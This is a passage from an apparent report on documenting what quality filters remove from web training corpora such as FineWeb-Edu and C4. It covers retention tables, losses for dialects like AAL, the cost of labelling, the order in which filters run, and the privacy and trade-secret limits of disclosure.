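| Everyday scenes, correct answers | 56% | 58% | 55% |
| Diaries, perplexity | 20 | 21 | 27 |
| AAL interviews, perplexity | 45 | 48 | 70 |

The strict cut scores best on exam questions, but the other rows show that its last two points come with worse results on everyday scenes and much worse predictions of diaries and AAL. A developer who looked only at exam questions would choose the strict cut and miss these losses.

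### Which entries are cheap

Developers can report overall retention with almost no extra work, because they already have the scores. They have usually also trained small models at several cut-offs to choose one. Existing classifiers can label topics and registers, and a random sample of a million pages is enough for common groups such as personal blogs, which would make up about 100,000 of those pages. Only about 1,000 pages would be labelled as AAL, and the strict cut would keep five of them, so the developers would need to add more pages with rare labels.

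Penedo and colleagues already calculated removal rates by group for FineWeb2, though for a different purpose. They grouped pages by how many copies the crawl contained and used the rates to decide which pages to repeat in training.

Server location is an easy but unreliable way to estimate which region a page comes from. Dodge and colleagues used it and found that 51 per cent of a sample of C4's pages were hosted in the United States, while India hosted only 3.4 per cent as many. Some of that gap is misleading, since many websites use servers in other countries.

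Documenting what a filter removes mainly takes people's time. Checking 300 pages from before filtering and 300 from after it for each of the six labels would take 60 hours, at a minute a page for 3,600 pages. That would estimate each error rate to within about 6 percentage points. Finding the AAL that the detector missed would take much longer, because a reader would have to read about 1,000 unlabelled pages to find one example.

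### Limits of disclosure

A report on one filter can be misleading because filters run in sequence. Suppose 30 out of 100 pages fail a punctuation rule, 30 fail a quality classifier, and 20 fail both. Whichever filter runs first removes 30 pages, and the other removes only 10. To compare them fairly, developers would have to run both on the same pool and record which ones each page fails. They should also report the total loss from the original crawl, since a language identifier might remove most of a dialect before the quality filter runs.

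Documenting what a filter removes does not ensure that anyone will correct the loss. Hugging Face's perplexities for AAL tweets have been public since 2024, but researchers at Google still reused the FineWeb-Edu instructions in 2026. They may have had good reasons, but they did not have to give them just because the figures were public.

More detailed reports could also harm the people who wrote the pages. A public list of pages labelled by their writers' apparent race or home region would be dangerous even if every label were correct. Publishing the sample of dropped pages could bring new readers to someone's diary. Hugging Face replaces email addresses and public IP addresses in FineWeb, but doing the same in the sample would not hide the names of a diarist's friends. It would be safer to publish only the counts and let approved researchers read the sample.

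Companies treat their filtering recipes as trade secrets, and a table of retention rates would partly reveal them. Common Crawl is public, so a competitor could measure how common each topic is there, multiply by the retention rates, and estimate the mix of topics in a company's web text. Companies could give away less by publishing broad bands, for example stating that the filter kept personal blogs at under a quarter of the average rate. They could also show the full table to an outside auditor. Secrecy is not an obstacle for FineWeb-Edu, because its pool, classifier and cut-off are all public. Outside researchers could fill in most of the specimen for it without Hugging Face's help.
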